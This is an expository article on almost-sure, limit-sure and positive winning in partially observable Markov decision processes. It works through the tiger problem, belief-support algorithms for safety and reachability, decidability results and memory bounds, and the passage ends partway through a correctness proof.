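# Decidable qualitative objectives in partially observable Markov decision processes

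## POMDPs, objectives, and what it means to win with probability one

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of an agent that acts on a system whose state it cannot see. At each step the agent picks an action, the system moves at random to a new state, and the agent gets an observation that gives some information about that state, often too little to identify it. Operations researchers introduced the model in the 1960s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) did much to establish it in artificial intelligence. The paper opens with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, so even with a map it has to work out where it probably is.

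In most work on POMDPs, actions carry rewards and the aim is to find the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. Researchers in formal verification usually fix a goal instead, and ask whether the agent can meet it with probability one or, failing that, with probability above zero. These questions are called qualitative, while questions about other probability thresholds, such as whether the agent can succeed with probability at least 0.9, are quantitative.

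Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give two reasons to care about the qualitative version. First, some applications require probability one. For example, the designer of a scheduler that randomly picks which thread of a program runs next wants every thread to make progress with probability one. Second, when a lower threshold would be enough, it is hard to choose one because the model's probabilities are simplifications.

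### The model and its strategies

A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the observation probability $O(s',a,o)$ is the chance that the agent then observes $o$. The agent knows these probabilities and those of the possible starting states in advance, but it does not see the current state directly. If every observation identifies the state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), also called fully observed.

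Some papers give each state one fixed observation, while others attach a random signal to each transition. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) use signals in *Revelations* and point out that translating between the two formats causes only a polynomial increase in size, so results carry over.

A strategy (many papers say "policy") is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the past actions and observations. A pure strategy never randomises. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, also describe a strategy as a machine with memory, in which one function picks the action based on the current memory value and observation, and another updates the memory. A strategy has finite memory if it needs only finitely many memory values. It is memoryless if it needs only one, so that its choice depends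 only on the latest observation. Unless a memory limit is stated, a strategy may use unbounded memory, for instance to count every step since the start.

### The tiger problem

A standard example comes from Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side otherwise. In the original, opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and each listen loses 1. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

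For qualitative questions, it is simpler to end the game when the agent first opens a door. The game then has four states: tiger left, tiger right, escaped and dead. The last two are permanent, and the agent can tell when it is in either of them. The tiger is equally likely to start on either side.

What the agent knows at any moment fits into its belief, the probability distribution over states given everything it has done and observed. If the belief is $b$, and the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new belief is

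$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each possible new state after the action. The factor in front weights this probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the agent needs to keep only the belief, because given the belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state.

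Listening does not move the tiger, so in this problem the sum is just the old belief. Suppose the first report is "left". The weight for tiger left is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight for tiger right is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. They add up to 0.5, and after rescaling the belief in the left side is 0.85. A second "left" gives weights 0.7225 and 0.0225, hence a belief of 0.970. After a third it is 0.995. In general each report multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85/0.15 = 17/3, so only the lead matters, meaning the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other. With a lead of $d$ the belief in the favoured side is

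$$\frac{1}{1+(3/17)^d}.$$

Four reports of "left" and one of "right" leave the agent exactly where three reports of "left" would have.

The belief support is a coarser record. It is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability, so it keeps track of what is possible and drops how likely it is. (Terminology is a trap here: in their 2013 paper Chatterjee and colleagues use the word "belief" for this set.) From a support $B$, action $a$ and observation $o$ lead to

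$$B' = \{\, s' : O(s',a,o)>0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

The agent's support at the start is {tiger left, tiger right}. A report of "left" has positive probability (0.15) even when the tiger is on the right, so tiger right stays in the set. Repeated reports of "left" raise the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, then 0.970, then 0.995, but the support stays the same however many reports arrive.

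A POMDP can have infinitely many reachable beliefs, but with $n$ states it has at most $2^n-1$ supports. One can therefore build a finite, fully observed model whose states are the supports and in which an action leads from a support to each support that some observation could produce. Belly and colleagues call this model the belief-support MDP. Because supports discard the original probabilities, they make all possible successors equally likely. In the tiger problem, the agent can reach only three states of this MDP. Listening leads from {tiger left, tiger right} back to itself, and opening either door leads to {escaped} or to {dead}. Whether conclusions about the belief-support MDP also hold for the POMDP depends on the goal and on the sense of "winning".

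### Almost-sure, limit-sure, positive and quantitative winning

Suppose the goal is to escape. The weakest requirement is positive winning, which means that some strategy meets the goal with probability greater than 0. The agent can satisfy this by opening a door immediately, because it then escapes half the time.

Quantitative winning requires a strategy that succeeds with probability at least some threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.9, opening the door opposite the first report is not enough, because it succeeds with probability 0.85. If the agent instead listens until one side leads by two reports and then opens the opposite door, it escapes with probability 0.970. Kaelbling and colleagues found this rule optimal for their version with restarts and discounted rewards. With a penalty of 100 for the tiger and a prize of 10 for escaping, a 3% risk of the tiger is worth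 taking to avoid the penalties for further listening.

The agent can also wait for a longer lead. Each report favours the true side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side with probability 0.15, so the true side's lead grows by 0.7 per report on average, and for any $d$, one side eventually gets ahead by $d$ with probability one. At that moment the probability that the leading side is wrong is $(3/17)^d/(1+(3/17)^d)$. A lead of eight brings this below one in a million, takes about eleven reports on average, and requires only a counter running from −8 to 8. So for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy escapes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is called limit-sure winning.

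Almost-sure winning requires a single strategy that meets the goal with probability exactly 1, and the tiger problem has none. If a strategy never opens a door, the agent never escapes. Any other strategy opens a door with positive probability after some finite sequence of reports. Each report can occur whichever door the tiger is behind, so the whole sequence can too. The agent therefore has a positive probability of opening the tiger's door. That probability may be tiny, but even a randomised strategy cannot reduce it to zero.

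*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limit-sure from almost-sure winning using the value of an objective, which is the least upper bound of the success probabilities over all strategies. Limit-sure winning means that the value is 1, and almost-sure winning means that some strategy attains it. In a finite, fully observed MDP the two coincide for all the objectives below, because an optimal strategy always exists. They can differ under partial observation, when the agent can always become a little more certain by waiting but never certain enough to win with probability 1.

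Limit-sure winning also depends on probabilities that the supports leave out. If the accuracy of listening is 0.5 instead of 0.85, the reports carry no information, no strategy escapes with probability above one half, and limit-sure winning fails. Yet the supports and every transition in the belief-support MDP stay the same. At an accuracy of 0.5001, limit-sure winning is possible again, though the agent must listen many times. No method that uses only supports can distinguish these cases. The answers for positive and almost-sure winning, however, are the same at all three accuracies. Almost-sure winning becomes possible only when listening never errs, or when some reports reveal the tiger's side with certainty, as in the variant that Belly and colleagues study.

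Chatterjee and colleagues argued in 2013 that qualitative analysis is robust to errors in the transition probabilities. This holds for escaping the tiger with probability one, provided the errors do not turn a zero into a positive number or the reverse. It does not hold for limit-sure winning, which is also often called "qualitative".

Winning with probability one is weaker than winning with certainty. For example, a robot may have to push a sticking door that opens with probability one half at each push. If it keeps pushing, it gets through with probability one, although an endless run of failures is possible and has probability zero. For a goal of the form "this never happens", the two notions are equivalent. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, and a finite sequence of possible steps always has positive probability, so a strategy that avoids the violation with probability one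 avoids it on every possible run.

### Objectives

An objective is a set of infinite runs that count as successes. Five kinds cover nearly everything in the literature on qualitative analysis:

- Reachability: visit a target state at least once. A delivery robot has to bring one parcel to the front desk.
- Safety: never visit a bad state. A robot vacuum cleaner must not fall down the stairs.
- Büchi (after the logician Julius Richard Büchi): visit the target states infinitely often. A night-watch robot has to keep returning to the boiler room, with no last visit.
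- coBüchi: visit the bad states only finitely often. A robot mower may cross the flower bed while it is finding its bearings, but from some point on it must stay off for good.
- Parity: each state carries a whole number, its priority, and the largest priority that the agent sees infinitely often must be even. Give a warehouse robot priority 2 for a completed delivery, 3 for blocking the fire exit and 1 for everything else. It wins if it goes on delivering forever and blocks the exit only finitely often.

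The first four objectives are special cases of the fifth. A Büchi objective is a parity objective with priority 2 on the targets and 1 elsewhere, and a coBüchi objective has 1 on the bad states and 0 elsewhere. A reachability objective becomes a Büchi objective if the system stays in the target once it reaches it. Similarly, a safety objective becomes a coBüchi objective if the system stays in a bad state once it reaches one. Parity objectives matter because they can express every ω-regular property, meaning every property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. These include every property expressible in linear temporal logic, a common specification language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

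Several papers, including Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger's, use the opposite convention and require the *smallest* priority seen infinitely often to be even. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts between the two conventions, because it reverses the order and keeps even priorities even.

For a given objective, the winning region is the set of belief supports from which the agent can meet it almost surely. In the tiger problem, with escape as the objective, {tiger left} and {tiger right} belong to the winning region because an agent that knows where the tiger is can open the other door. The set {tiger left, tiger right} belongs only if the objective is weakened to staying alive, since the agent can then listen forever. A shield is a runtime filter that uses the winning region to allow only actions that keep a guarantee attainable.

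### Which questions have an algorithm

An algorithm for one of these questions takes a complete description of a POMDP and an objective as input and must answer yes or no. Four terms from complexity theory describe how hard the question is to answer.

NLOGSPACE contains the problems that a machine allowed to guess can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. A typical example is finding a path between two points of a directed graph. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with working memory polynomial in the input's size. Cassandra and colleagues cite the example of finding the best strategy for a POMDP with rewards over a fixed, finite number of steps. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input's size. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory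 it uses.

Each of the first three classes is contained in the next, and polynomial time lies between NLOGSPACE and PSPACE. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no EXPTIME-complete problem has one either.

In 2009 Chatterjee and colleagues completed the following table for POMDPs where strategies may use unlimited memory. They proved several entries and took others, including the undecidability results, from earlier work.

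| Objective | Positive winning | Almost-sure winning |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Parity | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If the agent sees the state, all ten questions can be decided in polynomial time. Positive reachability is NLOGSPACE-complete in this case too, and the other nine are complete for polynomial time. A pure memoryless strategy is also enough whenever any strategy is. Memoryless strategies are not always enough in POMDPs. In the tiger problem, an agent that chooses a door using only the latest report escapes with probability 0.85, and all the higher probabilities came from counting reports.

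Much of the extra computation comes from the number of supports, which are sets of possible states. For almost-sure reachability, safety and Büchi objectives, an algorithm can treat each support as a state of a fully observed problem. This takes little time relative to the size of the new problem, but a POMDP with 20 states can have 1,048,575 supports, and one with 40 states can have more than a trillion. The completeness results rule out any general method that avoids exponential time.

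Positive reachability avoids this because it does not depend on observations. It can be decided on a graph that has an arrow from one state to another whenever some action can cause that move. If a path leads from the start to the target, an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random will follow it with positive probability, and if there is no path, no strategy can reach the target. Deciding positive reachability is therefore the graph problem from the definition of NLOGSPACE. In 2013 Chatterjee and colleagues listed it as PTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Both labels could be right only if NLOGSPACE and polynomial time were the same class, which nobody has shown and few expect. The path argument is short and leaves little room for error, so the entry should be NLOGSPACE.

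In the middle rows of the table, an algorithm can decide whether the night-watch robot can keep returning to the boiler room forever with probability one. No algorithm can decide in general whether it can do so with positive probability, although that question sounds easier. For the mower and the flower bed, the positive-probability question is decidable and the probability-one question is not. The hardness and undecidability results in the table hold even for *visible* objectives, where the observations alone determine whether a run succeeds, so the difficulty does not depend on goals the agent cannot check.

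The quantitative questions are undecidable for all five kinds of objective. Chatterjee and colleagues list limit-sure winning as EXPTIME-complete for safety and undecidable for the other four. In December 2025, Asadi and colleagues still described almost-sure reachability as decidable for general POMDPs and limit-sure reachability as undecidable. The tiger problem can be solved with a page of arithmetic because it has only two doors and its reports are independent, but no algorithm can do the same for every POMDP.

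## Staying safe forever in a loop of hidden length

Almost-sure safety is the simplest question that can be answered completely using belief supports. The tiger problem hardly tests this, because the agent can stay alive by listening forever. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee and colleagues built a harder case, in which the agent has to keep moving and keep count to stay safe.

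### Two loops that look the same

The version with two loops has seven states. The agent begins at a start state, which it can recognise. Its first move takes it, with probability one half each, to the first position of a short loop with two positions or of a long loop with three. All five loop positions give the same observation. The seventh state is bad, and nothing leads out of it. The agent has three actions:

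- The first action and the second action are "loop actions". Either one moves the agent to the next position of its loop or, half the time, drops it back at the start. However, the first action is fatal (it leads to the bad state) at the last position of the short loop, and the second action is fatal at the last position of the long loop.
- The exit action takes the agent back to the start from the last position of either loop. Anywhere else it is fatal.

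If the agent knew which loop it was in, it could ignore its position, because always playing the second action is safe in the short loop and always playing the first is safe in the long one. An agent that doesn't know its loop and always plays the first action enters the short loop on half of its visits, reaches the last position on half of those, and dies there. It therefore has a one-in-four chance of dying per visit and survives ten visits with probability about 0.06.

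What the agent can do is count its steps since it left the start. Write $a_1, a_2$ for the positions of the short loop and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for those of the long one. The count then determines the support:

| Step in the loops | Belief support | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\{a_1, b_1\}$ | first, second |
| 2 | $\{a_2, b_2\}$ | second |
| 3 | $\{a_1, b_3\}$ | first |
| 4 | $\{a_2, b_1\}$ | second |
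| 5 | $\{a_1, b_2\}$ | first, second |
| 6 | $\{a_2, b_3\}$ | exit |

At step 2, for instance, the agent may be at the end of the short loop, so the first action is unsafe, and the exit action would be fatal at $b_2$. At step 6, each loop action is fatal in one of the two loops, but the exit action is safe because the agent is at the last position of whichever loop it is in. The agent then returns to the start and begins counting again. An agent that follows the table never reaches the bad state. It needs the last row on only one visit in 32, when it is still in the loops at step 6.

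### Deleting supports until nothing changes

Two loops are few enough to solve by inspection. The general method is to start with every support that looks safe now and delete those that cannot remain safe:

1. List all belief supports that contain no bad state.
2. For each support on the list, look for an action whose possible successor supports are all on the list too. Delete the support if it has no such action.
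3. Repeat step 2 on the shorter list until a pass deletes nothing.

In symbols, let $\mathrm{succ}(B,a,o)$ be the support that follows $B$ after action $a$ and observation $o$, and let $W_0$ be the initial list. Then

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, B \in W_k : \text{for some } a \text{ and every possible } o,\ \mathrm{succ}(B,a,o) \in W_k \,\}.$$

The list is finite and only shrinks, so the passes eventually end. The remaining supports form the largest collection of safe supports that the agent can stay inside forever, known as the greatest fixed point of the deletion step.

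An agent might not notice that it has entered the bad state, and its support would then contain both bad and safe states. In their construction, Chatterjee and colleagues split such a support in two, as if the agent could tell the difference. This does not change the answer, because a run that enters the bad state has already failed, whatever the agent does afterwards.

In the two-loop case the initial list has 32 supports: the start on its own and the 31 nonempty sets of loop positions. The first pass deletes the seven that contain $a_2$, $b_3$ and at least one more position, because $a_2$ rules out the first action, $b_3$ rules out the second, and the extra position rules out the exit. The second pass deletes the five remaining supports that contain $a_1$, $b_2$ and at least one more position, because any safe move takes them to a support that the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes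 $\{a_1, a_2, b_1\}$ and $\{a_2, b_1, b_2\}$, the fourth deletes $\{a_1, b_1, b_3\}$, and the fifth deletes nothing.

The 17 supports that survive are the start, the five single positions, all ten pairs (including the six in the table) and $\{b_1, b_2, b_3\}$. For a deleted support, the number of actions an agent can take without risk is one less than the number of the pass that deleted it. For example, the fourth pass deleted $\{a_1, b_1, b_3\}$. From there, an agent can safely play the actions first, second and first, in that order, which brings it to $\{a_2, b_1, b_3\}$, where every action might kill it.

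Doyen and Raskin, in *Games with Imperfect Information*, give the same procedure for fully observed safety games and state that it runs in linear time. Achieving linear time takes some bookkeeping, because rescanning the whole list at every pass is slower. When the procedure is applied to supports, its running time is linear in the size of the belief-support MDP, not of the POMDP.

### Why the algorithm is correct

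Every support on the final list has an action whose successors are all on the list. An agent that starts with a support on the list, tracks it and always plays such an action therefore keeps its support on the list forever. The true state always lies in the support, and no support on the list contains a bad state, so the agent is safe on every possible run. This is the strongest form of winning, often called sure winning.

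Now take a support $B$ that pass $k$ deleted, and let the agent use any strategy at all, randomised or not. Follow the strategy's most likely action at each step. Whatever this action is, some observation leads to a support that an earlier pass deleted or that contains a bad state. After at most $k$ steps this produces a possible history that ends in a support with a bad state in it. By the definition of a support, some sequence of states begins in $B$, fits the history and ends in that bad state. Let $s_0$ be its first state, $b$ the agent's belief at $B$, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $\eta$ the smallest positive product of a transition probability and an observation probability. The agent reaches a bad state with probability at least

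$$b(s_0)\left(\frac{\eta}{|A|}\right)^{k} > 0,$$

since at each step its most likely action has probability at least $1/|A|$.

The agent can be surely safe from a surviving support but cannot be even almost surely safe from a deleted one, so sure and almost-sure safety coincide. The bound does not depend on the strategy, so no sequence of strategies can push the risk from a deleted support towards zero. Limit-sure safety therefore coincides with the other two, which explains why limit-sure winning is decidable for safety and for none of the other four objectives.

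The algorithm uses only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. If the agent fell back to the start with probability 0.001 instead of one half, the table would stay the same. The bound above would change, but it would still be positive, which is enough for the proof.

One can therefore replace chance with an opponent who sees everything and can pick any possible successor. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) studies such games. It traces the construction with supports to John Reif's work on safety games and proves it correct for sure winning with any objective that depends only on the observations. Safety is the easy case, since a finite stretch of play is enough to show a violation. For other objectives a failure can take an infinite run, which the proof finds using König's lemma (an infinite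 tree with finite branching has an infinite path). The theorem does not settle the almost-sure question for POMDPs, because an opponent can make a sticking door stick forever, which has probability zero under chance.

### Storing only the largest winning supports

If the agent can stay safe when its support is $B$, it can also stay safe when its support is a nonempty subset of $B$, by playing as it would at $B$. The collection of supports from which it can stay safe is therefore downward-closed, meaning that it contains every nonempty subset of its members. The algorithm preserves this property at every pass, because each successor of a subset of $B$ is contained in a successor of $B$.

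A downward-closed collection is determined by its maximal members, the sets that no other member contains. In the two-loop case these are the start, the six pairs in the table, $\{a_1, a_2\}$ and $\{b_1, b_2, b_3\}$. A support is in the winning region exactly when it is a subset of one of these nine, so a program can store nine sets instead of 17. The nine sets form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another.

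The deletion step works directly on antichains. For a given action, the program picks one stored set per observation, finds the states from which every successor with that observation falls in the chosen set, and intersects the results over all observations. It does this for every action and every combination of choices, and keeps the largest sets. This can be slow because there can be many combinations. With two stored sets at each of 20 observations, there are 1,048,576. Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues prove in *Strategy Construction for Parity Games with Imperfect Information* that even deciding whether one such step produces a set of at least a given size is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

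Antichains can still save an exponential amount of work. In a family of reachability games with $2k+1$ states given by Berwanger and colleagues, the explicit construction generates exponentially many supports, while the antichain contains a single set at every pass and stops changing after $k$ passes. Their prototype, *Alpaga*, combines antichains with a compact encoding of sets. It produced a mutual-exclusion protocol for two processes that corresponds to Peterson's algorithm, a textbook solution. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025) lists uses of antichains beyond games with hidden states, in comparing automata, model checking and solving quantified Boolean formulas.

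Antichains can also record which actions are safe. Smaller supports leave the agent more freedom. At $\{a_2, b_2\}$, for example, only the second action is safe, but an agent that knows it is at $a_2$ can also exit. Kuijper and van de Pol (2009), in *Computing Weakest Strategies for Safety Games of Imperfect Information*, show that every solvable safety game has a most permissive strategy, which allows every action that any safe strategy could take. Reachability objectives have no such strategy in general. If the agent can always wait one more step and still reach the target, a strategy that permits waiting at every step also permits waiting forever.

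Kuijper and van de Pol compared an antichain algorithm for computing the most permissive strategy with a program that explores forward from the initial support, building supports as it meets them. They counted the operations in which each program computed a set's successors or predecessors. On nine random games with 32 states, the antichain algorithm needed fewer operations in four and more in five. It needed 18 operations against 327 in one game, and 207 against 11 in another. On nine games, each composed of four small interacting components, it needed fewer operations in seven. They warn that the comparison is not quite fair, because forward exploration computes the strategy only for supports the agent can reach. The games are also tiny and random, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on real models.

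### How much memory safety needs

A strategy for safety can use the current support as its memory, so exponentially many memory values are always enough. Doyen and Raskin describe a strategy that often needs fewer. It remembers only one of the largest winning supports that contain the current support, and plays an action that is safe there. For example, an agent that knows it is in the long loop can remember $\{b_1, b_2, b_3\}$ and keep playing the first action without tracking its position.

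Generalising the two-loop case shows that exponential memory can also be necessary. Take $n$ loops whose lengths are the first $n$ primes, with one loop action for each. Action $i$ is fatal at the last position of loop $i$, and the other rules stay the same. Let $N$ be the product of the lengths. At step $j$ the agent may be at the end of any loop whose length divides $j$, so action $i$ is safe unless the length of loop $i$ divides $j$. Because the lengths are distinct primes, $N$ is the first step that all of them divide. The exit action is unsafe before step $N$ and is the only safe action at step $N$.

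Suppose a strategy has fewer than $N$ memory values. On a stay that lasts until step $N$, some value must occur twice, at steps $i < j \leq N$. The strategy must play the exit action at step $N$, which is $N - j$ steps after step $j$. The memory value is the same at both steps and every position in the loops looks the same, so even a randomised strategy might make any choice at step $i$ that it might make at step $j$. With positive probability it therefore makes the same choices from step $i$ as from step $j$ and exits at step $N - (j - i)$, which is too early for at least one loop, unless an earlier action has already killed the agent.

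With only finitely many memory values, the agent also cannot make the risk per visit shrink towards zero. Each visit to the loops ends with probability one, leaving the agent either dead or back at the start, so in the long run it dies with probability one. Chatterjee and colleagues let the agent return to the start so that the bound covers positive winning as well as almost-sure winning. Berwanger and colleagues had earlier used prime loops in a reachability game against an opponent, but that version gives a bound only for pure strategies.

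If the ten loops have the first ten primes as their lengths, the POMDP has 129 loop positions, the sum of the primes, plus the start and the bad state. The safe strategy repeats only after 6,469,693,230 steps, the product of the primes. Antichains do not avoid this problem, because a safety strategy never needs more memory values than the antichain has members. A support that misses loop $i$ is safe, because the agent can play action $i$ forever. A support that touches every loop is safe only if it has exactly one position in each, since any extra position makes the exit action fatal when it is finally due. The antichain therefore has 6,469,693,230 members with one position per loop, ten that consist of all positions outside one loop, and the start. These roughly 6.5 billion members represent about $2.5 \times 10^{38}$ winning supports, but they are still far too many to be practical.

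The lemma claims only that the required memory is exponential in the number of loops, while the number of states grows polynomially with the number of loops. This is correct, but in the proof Chatterjee and colleagues also call the product exponential in the sum of the lengths, which is too strong. If the sum is $s$, the product is roughly $e^{\sqrt{s \ln s}}$ by standard estimates for primes. This grows faster than any polynomial in $s$ but much more slowly than $2^s$. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) uses the safer word "super-polynomial" for the related bound in reachability games.

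The count is also of memory values, not bits. A counter up to 6,469,693,230 fits into 33 bits, and a short program can replace the giant table. It counts the steps, plays any action whose loop length does not divide the count, and exits when all the loop lengths do. The difficulty with prime loops is finding such a rule by listing supports. A general algorithm cannot assume that a POMDP has a rule this short.

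An agent with ten loops probably wouldn't need the whole count either. At each step it has a one-half chance of falling back to the start, so it reaches the step where it must exit with probability $2^{-6{,}469{,}693{,}229}$ per visit. A strategy that counts correctly to 100 and then acts recklessly would survive more than $10^{30}$ visits on average, although it would still die eventually with probability one. If the chance of falling back were one in a billion per step, the agent would reach the exit step on about one visit in 650. The supports, the safe actions and the memory bound are identical in both versions, so they don't show how much a shortage of memory would matter in practice.

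Chatterjee and colleagues worked out how much memory the other objectives need in the worst case:

| Objective | Positive, pure strategy | Positive, randomised strategy | Almost-sure, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Linear | Memoryless | Exponential |
| Safety | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Büchi | No bound | No bound | Exponential |
| coBüchi | Exponential | Exponential | No bound |
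| Parity | No bound | No bound | No bound |

For positive reachability, a pure strategy must track its progress along a path to the target, which takes at most as many memory values as there are states. A randomised strategy needs no memory because it can pick actions at random. The entries marked "no bound" are exactly the undecidable questions. If an algorithm could compute a memory bound for one of them, it could decide the question by trying every strategy within that bound.

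The computation needed to decide safety depends heavily on how many states share an observation. In the prime loops, all 129 positions share one. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* points out that the construction with supports stays polynomial when the imperfect information is bounded. For example, if a POMDP has 1,000 observations and each fits only three states, at most seven supports go with each observation, so the algorithm has at most 7,000 supports to check for 3,000 states.

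## Reaching a goal with probability one when arrival is never announced

An agent is safe as long as its belief support contains no bad state. Reaching a target can't be tested the same way, because an agent can reach the target with probability one even if its support never lies entirely inside it. Consider a chain with two states, a start state and a target. From the start state the system stays where it is or moves to the target, each with probability one half, and it never leaves the target. The agent has only one action and both states give the same observation, so its support always contains the start state.

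After $k$ steps the system has reached the target with probability $1-2^{-k}$, so it eventually reaches it with probability one. However, the support goes from {start} to {start, target} and stays there forever, because the system could always still be at the start. No path in the belief-support MDP leads from {start} to {target}, so a test that looks for a support inside the target incorrectly returns "no".

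A looser test, which accepts any support that contains a target state, is too weak. Suppose the system moves from the start to either the target or a pit, each with probability one half, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Its support becomes {target, pit} and contains a target state from then on, but the system reaches the target with probability only one half.

The supports are still enough to settle the question because, as *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) points out, whether an agent can win almost surely from a belief depends only on the belief's support. A strategy that wins with probability one from a belief must win with probability one from every state in the support, so it also does so from any other belief with the same support. Neither test checks that each possible state has its own route to the target, or that the actions along this route do not ruin the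 agent's chances if it is really in one of the other states.

### Marking pairs of a support and a state

The algorithm assumes that the system stays in the target once it arrives. If it doesn't, one can change the model so that it does. This doesn't alter any strategy's probability of reaching the target, because it affects only what happens after the first arrival.

The algorithm keeps a list $W$ of supports and looks at pairs $(B,s)$, where $B$ is on the list and $s$ is a state in $B$. The agent knows $B$ but not $s$. As in the safety algorithm, an action is allowed at $B$ if every support that could follow is on the list.

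1. Put every support on the list.
2. Mark every pair $(B,s)$ in which $s$ is a target state.
3. Mark a pair if some allowed action can lead from it to a marked pair. Repeat this until it adds no new marks.
4. Delete every support that has an unmarked state. If this deletes anything, erase all marks and go back to step 2.

In symbols, let $T$ be the set of target states and $\mathrm{Allow}(B,W)$ the set of actions allowed at $B$. Steps 2 and 3 then compute

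$$X_0 = \{(B,s) : B \in W,\ s \in B \cap T\},$$

$$X_{i+1} = X_i \cup \{(B,s) : \text{some } a \in \mathrm{Allow}(B,W) \text{ can lead from } (B,s) \text{ to a pair in } X_i\}.$$

An action can lead from $(B,s)$ to $(B',s')$ if it can take the system from $s$ to $s'$ with an observation that changes the support from $B$ to $B'$. A mark requires only one successful outcome, however unlikely, whereas the list depends on every possible outcome.

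In the two-state chain, step 2 marks the target wherever it occurs, and step 3 marks the start state because it can lead to the target. The algorithm deletes nothing and correctly returns "yes". In the version with a pit, no action leads out of the pit, so the first pass deletes every support that contains it. The next pass deletes every support that contains the start state, since the only action there can lead to a deleted support.

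### Waking a probe that cannot reply

For an example with a real choice of actions, imagine a ground station that has to wake a distant probe. The probe listens on channel 1 or channel 2, with equal probability, and its transmitter is dead, so the station never learns whether it has succeeded. The station has three actions:

- A call on channel 1 wakes a probe that is listening on channel 1 with probability one half and otherwise has no effect.
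- A call on channel 2 does the same for a probe that is listening on channel 2.
- A strong pulse always wakes a probe that is listening on channel 1, but it breaks one that is listening on channel 2.

The four states are channel 1, channel 2, awake and broken, which gives 15 supports. On the first pass, every action is allowed, and the algorithm marks every pair except those in which the probe is broken. It therefore deletes the eight supports that contain the broken state. On the second pass, the pulse is no longer allowed when the probe might be on channel 2. The calls are still allowed, and they are enough to mark every remaining pair, so the algorithm stops with seven winning supports, including {channel 1, channel 2}.

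The station can now pick one of the two calls at random in each round. One possible sequence of calls changes its belief as follows:

| Round | Call | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Channel 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Channel 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Channel 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 4 | Channel 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

From the first round on, the support is {channel 1, channel 2, awake}. In each round a sleeping probe wakes with probability 1/4, because the station picks the right channel half the time and a call on that channel works half the time. The probability that the probe is still asleep after $k$ rounds is therefore $(3/4)^k$, which tends to zero. A station that only called on channel 1 would produce the same supports but eventually wake the probe with probability only 1/2. The algorithm therefore checks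 every state in a support separately.

A small change to the probe makes almost-sure success impossible. Suppose a call on channel 2 sends a probe that is listening on channel 1 into a deep sleep, from which only the strong pulse can wake it. There are now five states and 31 supports, and the algorithm needs more passes:

1. The first pass deletes the 16 supports in which the probe might be broken.
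2. The second deletes the four remaining supports that contain both channel 2 and deep sleep. A probe in deep sleep needs the pulse, which would break a probe on channel 2.
3. The third deletes {channel 1, channel 2} and {channel 1, channel 2, awake}. A call on channel 2 could now lead to a deleted support, so only calls on channel 1 are allowed, and these never wake a probe on channel 2.
4. The fourth deletes nothing and leaves nine supports.

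The starting support is not among the nine, but the station can call $k$ times on channel 1 and then switch to channel 2 for good, which fails with probability only $2^{-(k+1)}$. Success is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure, as in the tiger problem. Belly and colleagues credit Gimbert and Oualhadj with proving that limit-sure reachability is undecidable in general.

### Why random play wins, and why deleted supports are lost

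An agent that tracks the support and plays all allowed actions with equal probability never leaves the final list. Every pair on that list is marked, and its rank is the number of rounds of step 3 that the algorithm needed to mark it, so pairs with a target state have rank 0. From any other pair, some allowed action can lead to a pair of lower rank. The agent picks this action with probability at least $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The action then leads to a pair of lower rank with probability at least $\eta$, the smallest positive product of a transition probability and an observation probability.

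If $m$ is the largest rank, the agent reaches the target within $m$ steps with probability at least

$$p = \left(\frac{\eta}{|A|}\right)^m > 0.$$

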